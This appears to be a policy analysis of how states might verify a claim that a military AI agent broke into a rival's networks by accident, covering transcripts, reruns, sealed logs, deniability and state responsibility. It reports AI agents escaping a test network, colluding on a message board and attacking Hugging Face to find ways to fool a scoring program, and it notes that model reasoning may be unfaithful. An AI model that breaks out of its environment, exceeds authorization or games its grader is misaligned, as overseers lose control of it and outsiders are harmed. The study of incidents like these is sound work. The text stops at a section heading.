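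It is more useful to ask whether the agent's task explains the route it took than whether the targets had military value, which is what analysts tend to ask. The path from the electricity company to the water utility would make sense if the agent was looking for more of the software it had orders to test, but also if an officer wanted a foothold in State B's utilities and wrote the task accordingly. State B can learn a little more by asking other countries whether the same intruder broke into systems there. If the agent also broke into a dairy and a university in two neutral states, it becomes harder to imagine that an officer planned the route.

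### What State B has to take from State A

Forging a transcript is hard because each command from the agent's nineteen hours in the electricity company's systems should match a trace on the company's machines, down to the minute. A forger would have to produce thousands of commands that fit traces he can't see. State B can make this harder by telling State A only the times of the server outage until the transcript arrives, just as detectives withhold details of a crime that only the culprit would know.

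The comparison works only for the part of the transcript that records what happened on State B's machines. The beginning of the run, when somebody typed the task and the agent got out of the test network, left no traces in State B, and any order would be in that part.

The agent's plain-language record of its reasoning may not help much in checking the claim, partly because it can be an unreliable account of why the model acted. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and looked at the cases where a model had used the hint to reach its answer. Of the two reasoning models they tested, one mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases and the other in 39 percent.

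Even honest reasoning would describe only what the agent knew. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told their agents that they were doing defensive testing, and the agents' notes would have reflected that. A colonel in State A who wanted the electricity company's files would not have needed to tell the agent. He could have given it the innocent task, left the internet connection in place, and relied on the model's known habits to lead it to the files. The transcript would then be entirely genuine and would look exactly like the record of an accident.

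So State B has to look at the people, which means relying on the mandate and the approval records, the weakest evidence in the table. A unit can write a harmless task description after the event, or pass on the real order by word of mouth. Records are harder to fake when copies exist in offices that have no reason to protect the unit. A proposal in Just Security would require senior officials to certify in advance that an AI system is fit for a cyber operation, and political leaders to certify that its use is appropriate. Five groups of congressional committees would hear about each decision, and about operations that exceeded their limits. The proposal concerns American companies that conduct operations for the government, but any state could adopt the idea. It would be less convincing to a rival than to a domestic court, because State B may regard the committees as part of the same government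 as the unit.

One check on the mandate doesn't require State B to read anything secret. State A could list the settings for every run of the same task without revealing the contents of the runs. If the unit ran the task 300 times and every machine had an internet connection, its officers were careless. If 299 machines had none, State B would want to know why the other one did.

### What a rerun can prove

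Suppose, in the invented case, that State A reruns the agent 100 times on a sealed network, and the agent tries to leave the network in 12 of those runs. This would not prove State A's claim, though its officials will be tempted to say it does.

A result showing that the model strays in 12 of 100 runs proves that the accident was possible, and it refutes any argument in State B that a properly instructed agent would never do such a thing. But the model would have the same tendency whether the officers who launched it were careless or wanted the intrusion. An officer who wanted an intrusion he could later disown would look for a model that strays this often. The result is therefore about equally likely under either explanation and does little to show which is true.

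A rerun in which nothing happens is also weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because operators run so many agents. Suppose the model escapes the network once in every 1,000 runs. A hundred reruns would then show no escape about 90 percent of the time, but 1,000 original runs would have had a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so even very rare behaviour was likely to appear.

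The conditions of a rerun matter as much as the number of runs. Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to a combination of circumstances. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. Hundreds of agents then found one another and pooled what they knew. A single agent with a solvable task would probably have behaved much better, and a rerun with one such agent would have made the real events look implausible. State B should therefore insist on choosing some of the conditions, and on a fingerprint of the model's files to confirm that the rerun uses the same model.

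In the Hugging Face case, no outsider could do a rerun because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

No outside check of an agent incident has yet gone further than the one by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, sixteen days after the attack ended, and spent six days in the company's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

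OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board the agents had used to talk to one another. They interviewed nine of the company's researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for what they wanted.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to see how they had got their answers. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face that would help them fool the program. An AI model sorted 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main motive. It classed about 60 as looking for such clues and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to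 check this sorting in detail.

The agents generally knew that they were out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A line like that in the transcript of State A's agent would support State A's claim, since it would show that the agent recognized a limit and crossed it.

A rival government should be more interested in what happened to the evidence between the visits than in the findings. On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took random messages from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one, but most of the authors were missing from the set. When OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample, it could trace only about a quarter of the messages about the attack to an agent in the set.

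For the third visit, OpenAI collected nearly 1,200 transcripts with a simple search, much like one the investigators had proposed. The investigators then traced 93 messages out of 100 to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the others to a likely author. OpenAI's first search had missed most of the agents, though nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding anything. But a rival who had received only the first set could not have told whether the omissions were accidental or deliberate. Without the message board to check against, it could not have known how much was missing either.

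Tracing messages would also help in disputes between states, because an officer who wanted an agent to enter a particular network could post the request on such a board himself, under another agent's name, and keep it out of the written task. Tracing every message to an agent that wrote it would rule this out. In the sample of 100, one message had no identifiable author. If the sample is representative, the same is true of several hundred of the roughly 63,000 text messages on the board, and a single message would be enough to give the order.

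The investigators disclosed that they examined only what the agents did between dates set by OpenAI. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the company's safeguards or its own investigation. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has acknowledged that a full inquiry, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months. Some of the agents' records were misleading, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

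They also depended heavily on AI to read the material, since a single transcript could be several novels long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them, but they don't know why. The cause was probably mundane, since OpenAI's staff did not connect the agents with Hugging Face until eight days later. Between rival states, though, the stop would have caused real trouble, because an analyst in State B who read that all the coordinators had stopped at once, at the height of the attack, would conclude that somebody had been in charge of them.

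### What an intelligence service would have to show

OpenAI wanted the outside investigators there and invited them back twice when they said their data was incomplete. The investigators worried that too harsh a report would discourage other companies from letting anyone in, and they admit this affected some of their drafting decisions. An intelligence service has no comparable reason to welcome a rival's experts, and those experts would have no reason to be lenient.

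The service would also give away much more. A complete transcript might reveal which other networks its agents have visited, as well as its tools and the software flaws it knows about. OpenAI had the right to remove anything non-public from the published report, and limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts, mostly to protect trade secrets. A military unit's transcript might contain secrets on every page.

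Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Governments could do the same. Such a statement lets readers know whether the people who saw the removed material thought it mattered, without revealing the material. How much weight readers give it should depend on how far they trust those people.

Like METR, State B's experts could not read a thousand transcripts by hand, so they would need an AI model to help. Choosing one would be harder for them than for METR, because they would not trust a model supplied by State A, and State A would not let them put its secrets into their own model. An openly available model might satisfy both sides if it runs on a machine that neither takes away afterwards, and if each first confirms that the model's files match the public ones.

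The investigators were not asked to find out whether anyone at OpenAI had wanted the attack, which is the kind of question State B cares about most. They examined which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid anything. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a commercial security firm, to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two outside checks are unusually good practice for a company. But a government that had ordered the intrusion could invite the same outsiders, give them the same access, and still get a favourable report on its agent.

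### Ways round the secrecy

State A and State B could ask a neutral third party, such as a technical agency in a small neutral country, to examine the evidence. State A would reveal its tools to the agency, which would tell State B only whether the records supported the claim. It would be hard to find an agency that both sides trust, that can keep secrets from both, and that has people who understand frontier models. METR has the skills, but it is American, and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept it as neutral in a dispute with Washington.

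An outside investigator also depends on the evidence the parties hand over. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and Moscow called it a spy flight. The United Nations aviation agency investigated without the flight recorders, which the Soviet Union had secretly recovered, and could do little more than list possible explanations. After Russia released the recorders, the agency reopened the case and concluded in 1993 that the crew had not noticed that the autopilot was holding a fixed heading. It took ten years to show that the airliner had strayed by accident because the state accusing it of spying had withheld the recorders.

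In a joint technical team, experts from both states would examine the records together. The great advantage is that State B's experts could ask follow-up questions. METR's three visits suggest how valuable this is, since each substantially changed the investigators' understanding. A joint team is also the most intrusive arrangement, because nobody knows at the start what the questions will turn out to cover. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint inquiry into India's stray missile, and Iraq kept the American team away from the pilot who hit the Stark.

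State A might find an inspection in a closed room easier to accept. State B's experts would read the transcripts in State A's building, take no copies, and agree on the wording of a short statement before they left. This is close to what METR and Redwood did. The experts would still remember what they read, and an experienced hacker could remember a software flaw.

Arms control offers a partial remedy. British and Norwegian scientists developed a device for checking nuclear warheads that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only whether the warhead passed. The equivalent for agents would be a search program that both sides have inspected and that returns only a number. State B could use it to count how many of the unit's tasks in the past year named the electricity company, or any company in State B. State B would learn about the unit's orders without seeing State A's tools. The search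 would not establish whether the records were complete, a problem State A would have had to address before the incident.

### Logs sealed in advance

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry carries a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code, so altering entry 40 changes its code and every code after it. Someone who controls the whole log can hide a change by recomputing the codes, unless an outsider already holds the latest one.

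This is how a cryptographic commitment would work between State A and State B:

1. Every hour, State A's logging machine computes a single code from the records of all its units' agent runs, mixed with a secret random number so that nobody can guess the contents.
2. State A sends the code to State B, or to a neutral office that keeps a list. It is 64 characters long and reveals nothing, not even whether any agent was running.
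3. After an incident State A discloses one run, together with the random number and the few intermediate codes that State B needs to recompute the hourly code.
4. If the result matches what State B received at the time, the record has not changed since that hour.

State A can disclose one run without the others because the machine combines the codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains. To check one run from a collection the size of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, State B would need 18 intermediate codes, which would take up less than a page.

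The arrangement would make State A's transcripts much stronger evidence. To deceive State B, State A would have to invent a false record within the hour, before it knew which of the agent's actions State B had detected, and that record would still have to match State B's traces. The arrangement would also protect an honest State A from the accusation that it wrote the innocent task description afterwards.

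The hourly code can't show that a record was true when State A sealed it. It also can't cover a machine that State A never connected to the log, which is the kind a state would use for an operation it meant to disown. Nor can it expose the colonel with the innocent task and the open connection, because all his records are genuine.

Logs are easier to use when each agent has its own identifier that nobody else can fake. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe several ways for companies to do this. An agent can prove its identifier cryptographically without a central registry, and a system can record every task that one agent delegates to another as a link that outsiders can verify. With these records, an investigator could follow a chain of instructions back to the person who started it. A US government standards centre began a project on agent identity and authorization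 in 2026. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that most organizations currently can't say what their AI systems have access to.

The agents on the message board had the same problem. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 had published keys by the end of 13 July. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature, a mistake governments could also make. Identifiers are also of little use when somebody has hijacked an agent, and Kurtz and Krawiecka note that state-backed hackers already steal the credentials that machines use.

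An intelligence service won't attach identifiers to its agents, so identifiers will mostly help with companies' agents. That still lets State B quickly resolve cases in which a private firm really was responsible. Most published proposals for verifying AI agreements between states help even less with the hypothetical incident. They deal mainly with large-scale training and the chips it requires, whereas State A's agent ran on one machine in one unit, using an existing model.

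### Putting odds on the invented incident

State B's staff can now combine their evidence, starting from the assumption that an accident and a deliberate act are equally likely. They count the intrusion as an accident only if nobody in State A's government wanted the agent in State B's networks, so an ordered operation that went too far counts as deliberate.

For each piece of evidence, the staff estimate how often they would see it in each case. Dividing the estimate for an accident by the other gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours an accident. All the numbers here are invented. The third row also depends on the staff's finding that neither company supplies a base or an arms factory.

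| Evidence | Chance of seeing it after an accident | Chance after a deliberate act | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1 |
| The notice came before any accusation | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| The targets had no military value | 80% | 40% | 2 | 6 to 1 |
| State A supplied transcripts | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 9 to 1 |

Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 percent probability that it was an accident. No single piece of evidence is strong, and the transcripts, which took the most work to obtain, add the least.

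Then somebody on the staff points out that State A could have staged the early notice. If it planned the intrusion, it could also have planned to report it six hours after it ended, so an early notice would be as likely after a deliberate act as after an accident. The first ratio, which was 3, becomes 1. The odds that the claim is true become 2 times 1.5, or 3 to 1, and the probability drops to 75 percent. This suspicion alone raises the chance that State B was attacked from one in ten to one in four.

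Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each story. Among deliberate acts, for example, states that send an early notice must be no more likely than others to hand over transcripts. That is doubtful, because a government that fakes openness would probably do so consistently. If such governments supply transcripts as often as honest ones do, State B learns nothing new from the transcripts once it has the early notice. The third ratio becomes 1, and the odds are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent.

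The table also leaves out evidence pointing to a deliberate act, which makes an accident look more likely than it should. If State B thinks the duty officer's seventeen hours of inaction are twice as likely after a deliberate act as after an accident, the ratio is one half, and the original odds of 9 to 1 in favor of an accident fall to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 percent.

The starting estimate matters more than any of this. A minister who begins by thinking State A is four times as likely to have acted on purpose will put the chance of an accident at only 69 percent after the same three items, and at 43 percent if he also thinks the notice was staged. He and his staff would then disagree about whether an accident is the likelier explanation, despite reading identical evidence. The calculation can't settle that, but it does show that most of the disagreement evidence could resolve concerns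 the notice. State B can therefore ask for the unit's alert records and the log of the minister's calls that night to find out when State A knew. It can also consider that, by giving notice, State A lost a way into the water utility that nobody in State B had found.

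## Whether the claim gives states new cover

State B's staff put the chance of an accident at 90 percent, or at 75 percent if State A staged its early notice. A government would stage a confession only if it expected to benefit, so State B's ministers want to know what State A would gain and lose by falsely blaming its agent.

### Whom a denial has to fool

Plausible deniability is a state's ability to disown an act because others cannot show that it ordered the act. In 1948, the US National Security Council defined covert operations as ones planned so that, if they were discovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them".

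In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) found that scholars disagree about whom such a denial has to fool. Some say it must keep other governments from learning which state was behind the act. Others say it must fool voters and legislators at home, from whom a leader hides his own part by blaming "rogue elephants" in the secret services. Gregory Treverton, who worked for the US Senate's first inquiry into the intelligence agencies, combined the two views, writing that early covert action let the government argue that "it, and failing that, at least the President, had not been involved".

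A government that can no longer hide its part in an operation can still protect its leader by saying the leader didn't know about it. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, testified in 1987 that he had hidden the payments to the rebels from the president so that Reagan could deny knowing about them.

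The claim protects more people than that, because State A admits that the intrusion came from its machine and its unit but denies that anybody there wanted it. A minister may also find an agent easier to blame than an official. One of the officers whom India dismissed over its stray missile went to court, and his case revealed details the government had withheld. An agent won't go to court, but it may leave a transcript that could also reveal such details.

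### Why governments issue denials that few believe

Many covert operations were never much of a secret. Cormac and Aldrich's examples include the CIA's failed landing in Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, which Moscow at first denied. Archives in the former Soviet bloc show that Soviet intelligence knew about many operations the West thought it had hidden. In such cases the sponsor's role was apparent but unacknowledged.

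A denial can be useful even when nobody believes it. It can let leaders threaten a rival without openly taking responsibility. When the CIA ran covert operations against Indonesia in the 1950s, one of its senior officials said it was time to hold President Sukarno's feet to the fire. That would not have worked if Sukarno had no idea who was behind the operations. A denial can also let leaders look decisive while they avoid answering to their legislatures for a risky operation. President Kennedy's approval rating was 82 percent after the Bay of Pigs, which astonished him.

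The victim may have a use for the denial too. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) separates deniability from uncertainty. A government can be sure who attacked it and still not say so, because it doesn't want the quarrel that an accusation would start. The paper also lists ways for a state to contest blame, including saying that a militia or group of hackers acting as its agent defied its wishes. A state that says its AI agent acted without authorization is making the same argument about a machine.

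In Sukin and Hedgecock's survey experiments, cadets at the US Military Academy were more willing to retaliate against attacks that the attacker could deny, but they chose milder responses. Their explanation is that a victim who backs down invites more attacks, while one who hits only the proxy barely hurts its sponsor. In *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, Williamson (2023) asked Americans about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. As Sukin and Hedgecock summarize his results, people blamed a state less when it had used a proxy, but they were just as keen to retaliate by force against the proxy.

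The studies tested cadets and survey respondents, not cabinets, and neither asked about AI agents. If the claim works like other denials, though, a State A that lies should still expect a blow, but a smaller one.

### What a liar would gain

Governments have spent years getting better at tracing intrusions, but much of that work doesn't help them answer this claim. If State B finds the name of a military server in its logs, State A can no longer say "it was not us". It can still say "our agent did it without authorization", which also explains the server name. State B would then have to prove what somebody in State A intended, and its logs contain little evidence of that.

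Real accidents also make the claim easier to believe. Before 2026, a cabinet would probably have dismissed a claim that software had broken into a foreign company on its own initiative. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted to such break-ins, and outside investigators have examined the largest. State B's staff started their calculation at even odds, which they would have had little reason to do two years earlier.

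*Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2025) describes how a government can exploit this kind of background. Even a secret operation that leaves no direct trace may be exposed by its result, because observers ask how else the result could have come about. The government can take an ineffective public action alongside the secret one, so that people attribute the result to the public action. The paper's main case is the CIA's overthrow of Guatemala's government in 1954. In State A, a testing programme known to be badly contained could serve as the public action. If three of its agents had already strayed into dairies and universities, few people would look hard at whether the state had sent the fourth deliberately.

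Operators who avoid intervening in the agent's actions, so as to leave no traces, also make a deliberate operation look more like an accident. But they are more likely to actually lose control of the agent.

Governments will deploy AI agents whether or not the claim gives them cover. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* points out that the US promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt agents quickly for both defence and disruption. The article also predicts that states will value agents because skilled hackers are scarce and an attacker could use agents against a whole sector at once. More agents will mean more genuine accidents, and more occasions on which a false claim of accident would be believed.

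### Mandates that leave room

When a state gives a permissive mandate, its claim can be true and it can still get what it wanted. In a variation on the invented case, State A's defence minister tells his generals that he wants tests to be as realistic as possible and doesn't need the details. A general tells the unit that the armed forces learned nothing from last year's tests on sealed machines. An officer who has read about the attack on Hugging Face leaves the internet connection in place and sets no limits in the task. The agent then breaks into the systems of the electricity company in State B.

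Nobody in that chain named State B. Each could swear that he ordered no intrusion, and the minister may never have admitted, even to himself, that he hoped for one. Something similar happened long before AI agents. In 1975, a US Senate committee investigating the CIA's assassination plots found the chain of command so ambiguous that it could not be certain at what levels officials had known of the plots and authorized them.

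The rules for secret operations don't easily cover a test that spills out of a laboratory. *Covert Action Reconsidered* quotes the American legal definition of covert action, which dates from the intelligence authorization act for 1991. It covers activities that an element of the government conducts or controls to influence conditions abroad without its role being apparent. A test that is supposed to stay in a laboratory isn't meant to influence anything abroad, so nobody has to sign for it as a covert action. An ordinary secret operation should have a signature somewhere, but a test that spills out has none, and the same would be true if the government were innocent.

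Just Security recommends requiring executive-level approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations with the most capable agents. The requirement would help most if it also covered tests with agents that can break into networks, since a minister who has signed a risk assessment can't easily say later that the risk never came up.

State B can make the same point to State A without any new rule. After the incidents of 2026, any unit running such an agent should have known that it might leave its test network. A missing limit doesn't prove that anybody wanted the intrusion, but somebody decided to run the agent without one. State B will get further by asking who made that decision than by asking who ordered the intrusion, because there may have been no such order.

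### What the lie costs

A state that makes the claim gives up the stronger defence of denying any involvement. Victims often fail to identify an intruder. Months after the attempts to get into the website of Canada's national library, nobody has publicly established whose agent made them. If State A had ordered the intrusion into the electricity company and State B had found no trace of its origin, State A would reveal that origin by claiming an accident. The claim is therefore most useful to a state that has already been caught or expects to be within days.

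State A would also be admitting that it could not control a tool capable of entering a water utility. Rivals would ask what else had got out, and so would allies that share networks or intelligence with State A. To make the story credible, State A would have to withdraw the agent, at least for a time, as OpenAI withdrew the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A government that had really lost control would want to do that anyway, but one that was lying would have to give up a weapon that had worked.

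The claim also gives State B records to ask for, which a denial does not. A government that says "our agent did it" has acknowledged that a machine, a task and probably a transcript exist. If it refuses to show them, it looks guilty. If it agrees, a unit that had typed the order into the task would have to hand over a record with that part missing.

The claim would also limit what the operation could achieve. Stolen files are useful only if somebody reads them, and if State A's diplomats later quoted a contract that only the electricity company had held, the claim would no longer be believable. An operation that has to disable one particular substation on one particular night can't look like the aimless activity of a malfunctioning program. The claim could plausibly cover only small, short, exploratory intrusions. That limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because a good deal of what states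 do to one another's networks is of this kind.

The claim becomes harder to believe each time a state uses it. State B might see a first accident as bad luck, but after a third it would conclude that State A is either lying or doesn't care enough to fix the problem, and it might respond in much the same way to both.

### Criminals, patriots and agents

States that could not hide where an intrusion came from have usually blamed people. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had taken the records of about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled background checks for government jobs. American officials suspected the Chinese government. That December, after the two governments held talks on cybercrime, Xinhua reported that an investigation had shown the theft to be a criminal case, not a state-sponsored attack. According to American press reports,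 China had arrested several hackers before President Xi's visit to Washington in September.

American officials could not confirm that the people under arrest had carried out the breach. Few in Washington were persuaded, and Just Security still describes it as the work of Chinese intelligence. In its account, China admitted a little by placing the thieves in China, and it offered something in return. The account came out during talks that both governments wanted to continue, and the talks did continue. It is hard to tell from outside whether the account helped or merely did no harm.

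Vladimir Putin made a looser version of the claim in June 2017. Asked about hacking and elections, he compared hackers to artists who paint if they wake up in a good mood. He suggested that hackers who felt patriotic might join the fight against people who spoke ill of Russia, but said the Russian state did not do this. A year later an American grand jury indicted twelve Russian military intelligence officers for hacking the Democratic Party. Sukin and Hedgecock say Russia's patriotic hackers were always a myth.

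Putin's version of the claim committed him to very little. He named nobody, accepted no duty to look for those responsible, and left open whether any Russian had been involved. A government that blames its own AI agent has less room to be vague.

| Explanation | What the state admits | What it denies | What the rival can ask for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was not us | Nothing | Any part in it | Little, unless it publishes its own evidence |
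| Patriots may have done it (Russia, 2017) | Perhaps that its citizens were involved | Any state role | An investigation |
| Criminals did it (China, 2015) | That the intruders were on its territory | Any state role | Names, arrests, a trial |
| An official exceeded his powers | That its own employee did it | That his superiors approved | Questioning and punishment |
| Our agent did it | That its own system and operator did it | That anybody intended it | The transcript, the task, a shutdown |

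A state that blames its own AI agent admits more than one that blames criminals or patriots, at least when the agent belongs to the armed forces. It is also less able to blame someone else's motives. A criminal has his own reasons to steal personnel files, and a state can arrest him for it. An agent's reasons come from the task and training people gave it, so questions about the agent soon become questions about its operator.

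When a private company operates the agent, the claim is much closer to China's account of 2015. The state says that somebody on its territory did it and promises to deal with them. It can then keep some distance from the act, which it could not do if its military operated the agent.

### Operations that companies run for governments

The United States is now setting up a program that makes this distance harder to measure. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets private companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) presents the program as a tool for law enforcement against organizations that attack Americans from abroad. Most of the computers involved will be in other countries, and some will belong to people who don't know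 that criminals are using them.

The White House memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), formally keeps the government in charge. A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. It can propose an operation to collect information undetected or to disrupt and destroy systems. Two directors, one from each department, must review every proposal and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The resulting action is "exclusively conducted on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government".

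With that sentence on record, Washington would find it hard to treat an approved operation as a private one. A rival would also know that written approvals exist and would want to see them. On these two points, the program gives less cover than an informal arrangement with friendly hackers would.

Just Security noted that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents, even long-running ones. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) argue in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, a legal analysis, that an agent that gets around its limits or escapes human oversight would by definition be operating outside government supervision. On that reading, a single action by the agent can turn a government operation into an unauthorized one without anyone in government deciding that it should.

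The company and the government would then want the approval read in opposite ways. Cooper and Chertoff explain that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity from lawsuits for conduct that the government did not specifically order or authorize. A company whose agent had broken into a foreign hospital would therefore argue that the approval covered the break-in, while the government, facing an angry foreign ministry, would argue that it did not. Both arguments would be plausible if the approval said "disrupt the group's servers" and the group was hiding on the hospital's machines. Neither would settle whether the company's conduct counts as the state's, because international law has its own tests for that.

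The memorandum requires a company to respond to an overrun by stopping, limiting the use of what it collected, and immediately notifying the program's coordination centre, which notifies the Justice Department. All its examples concern Americans, such as an operation that hits a computer in the United States by mistake. It does not require anyone to tell a foreign government whose systems the operation entered. Officials may still do so, but they have no deadline to cite when a colleague prefers to wait and see whether anyone has noticed.

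The definition of a target also causes confusion. It excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly" under its direction, but not groups that work for a government some of the time. Officials must also assume that a group has no such tie unless clear intelligence establishes one. Cooper and Chertoff think this may show an interest in going after the proxies of foreign states. A company's agent could therefore enter the systems of hackers who work part-time for a rival's intelligence service, and Washington and the rival would sincerely disagree about whether this was law enforcement or an attack on that service.

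In another version of the invented case, State A has copied this program. A company's agent is chasing a gang that sells stolen passwords and has been using a hacked server at State B's electricity company. The agent follows the gang into the server, takes the maintenance files and locks the engineers out. State A's ministry could truthfully say that a private company's agent had exceeded its authorization. State B would want to see what the directors had approved, but their decision would be in a file that State A had classified.

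The program's operating procedures were due by 11 October, but on 15 October DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that payment and protections for companies were still unresolved. China may be moving in a similar direction. According to *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, an opinion article in Fair Observer, Beijing revised its law on mobilizing civilian people and resources for national defence sixteen days after Trump signed the memorandum. The revised law falls far short of licensing hacking, but it does concern who acts for the state.

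### When a false claim beats silence

The gains and costs fit into one line. Suppose that State A ordered the intrusion, that State B has found it and is about to retaliate, and that State A can either say nothing or blame its agent. Four quantities matter:

- S is the retaliation that State A avoids if State B believes the claim.
- p is the chance that somebody exposes the lie.
- C is the extra penalty for exposure, on top of the retaliation that silence would have brought.
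- R is the cost of admitting an accident, which State A pays whether or not the lie holds.

The lie succeeds with probability 1 − p and then saves S. It fails with probability p and then costs C. So a false claim beats silence when

(1 − p)S > pC + R.

With S = 10, p = 0.3, C = 12 and R = 2, the left side is 7 and the right side is 5.6, so lying is worthwhile. If R rises to 4, the right side becomes 7.6 and lying is no longer worthwhile. The numbers are invented, and the units are only for comparison.

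Rearranging the line gives (S − R)/(S + C) as the highest chance of exposure at which lying is still worthwhile. This is about 36 percent when R is 2 and 27 percent when R is 4. The table changes one or two things at a time.

| What changes | S | p | C | R | Saved | Paid | Does the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.3 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Admitting an accident costs more | 10 | 0.3 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 | No |
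| The claim softens retaliation but doesn't prevent it | 6 | 0.3 | 12 | 2 | 4.2 | 5.6 | No |
| State B examines a second claim more closely | 10 | 0.4 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 6.8 | No |
| Admission costs more, but exposure would come years later and ministers count half the penalty | 10 | 0.3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | Yes |

The third row uses the cadets' milder retaliation, and it suggests that the claim protects a state less than the starting case implies. The last row is more worrying, because the ministers who tell the lie may be out of office when it is exposed.

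Even where lying helps a state, the gain is small. In the starting case, lying leaves State A 1.4 better off than staying silent, on a scale where the retaliation it fears is a loss of 10. That might persuade a government that has been caught to lie, but it is a poor reason to order an intrusion that the government would otherwise have thought too risky.

The same inequality applies to an honest State A, with p as the chance that State B wrongly decides it is lying. If that chance is 0.1, the left side is 9, and making the claim beats silence as long as R stays below 7.8. The liar in the starting case gives up the claim once R passes 3.4. Between those two figures, the burden of admitting an accident deters the liar but not the honest government. Limits on what a rival may ask for therefore matter, because they determine how high it can push R, and a rival that asks for too much will silence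 honest governments as well.

Permissive mandates undermine this separation. If the minister only asked for realistic tests and the officer only left a cable plugged in, there is no order to leak and little else to expose. That government's p might be as low as the honest government's, in which case no value of R would deter one without deterring the other. State B would have to examine the mandate, since the two governments differ only there.

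The formula leaves out several things that could reverse its answer, including what allies know. An agent that passed through an ally's network left traces there too, so the ally may know that the claim is false. It might keep quiet out of loyalty, or it might tell State B's friends after a change of government.

The company that built the model could also contradict a government that falsely blamed it, because the company would have its own records and customers to reassure.

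Domestic audiences can raise or lower R. Blaming a machine may protect a minister from a hostile parliament, in which case he gains by admitting an accident. It may also bring an inquiry into who left the test machine connected, and an inquiry that can question officers is more dangerous to a liar than anything State B could demand.

The formula also treats each claim in isolation. A government that is caught lying once will find it harder to explain a real accident later, perhaps one with much more at stake than some maintenance files. C should include that future harm, though a cabinet in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to count it. Some of the harm also falls on other governments, because if State A is exposed, State B will be slower to believe the next claim from a third state that has never lied.

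## What a state owes when the claim is true

Suppose State A's account is true and State B believes it. Nobody in State A's government wanted the agent in the electricity company or the water utility, and the duty officer really did mistake the alert for a fault. Under international law, that mostly doesn't close the matter, even if State A's diplomats expect it to, because a state can be responsible for an act that none of its officials intended.

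Lawyers take the rules from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds every state. The legal status of some is still unclear, according to *State responsibility*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. In GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), Chinese and European experts also work from these articles. They distinguish three kinds of attribution: technical, which traces an intrusion to a machine; political, in which a government names a culprit; and legal, the only kind that can establish that a state has committed a wrongful act.

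### Whose act it was

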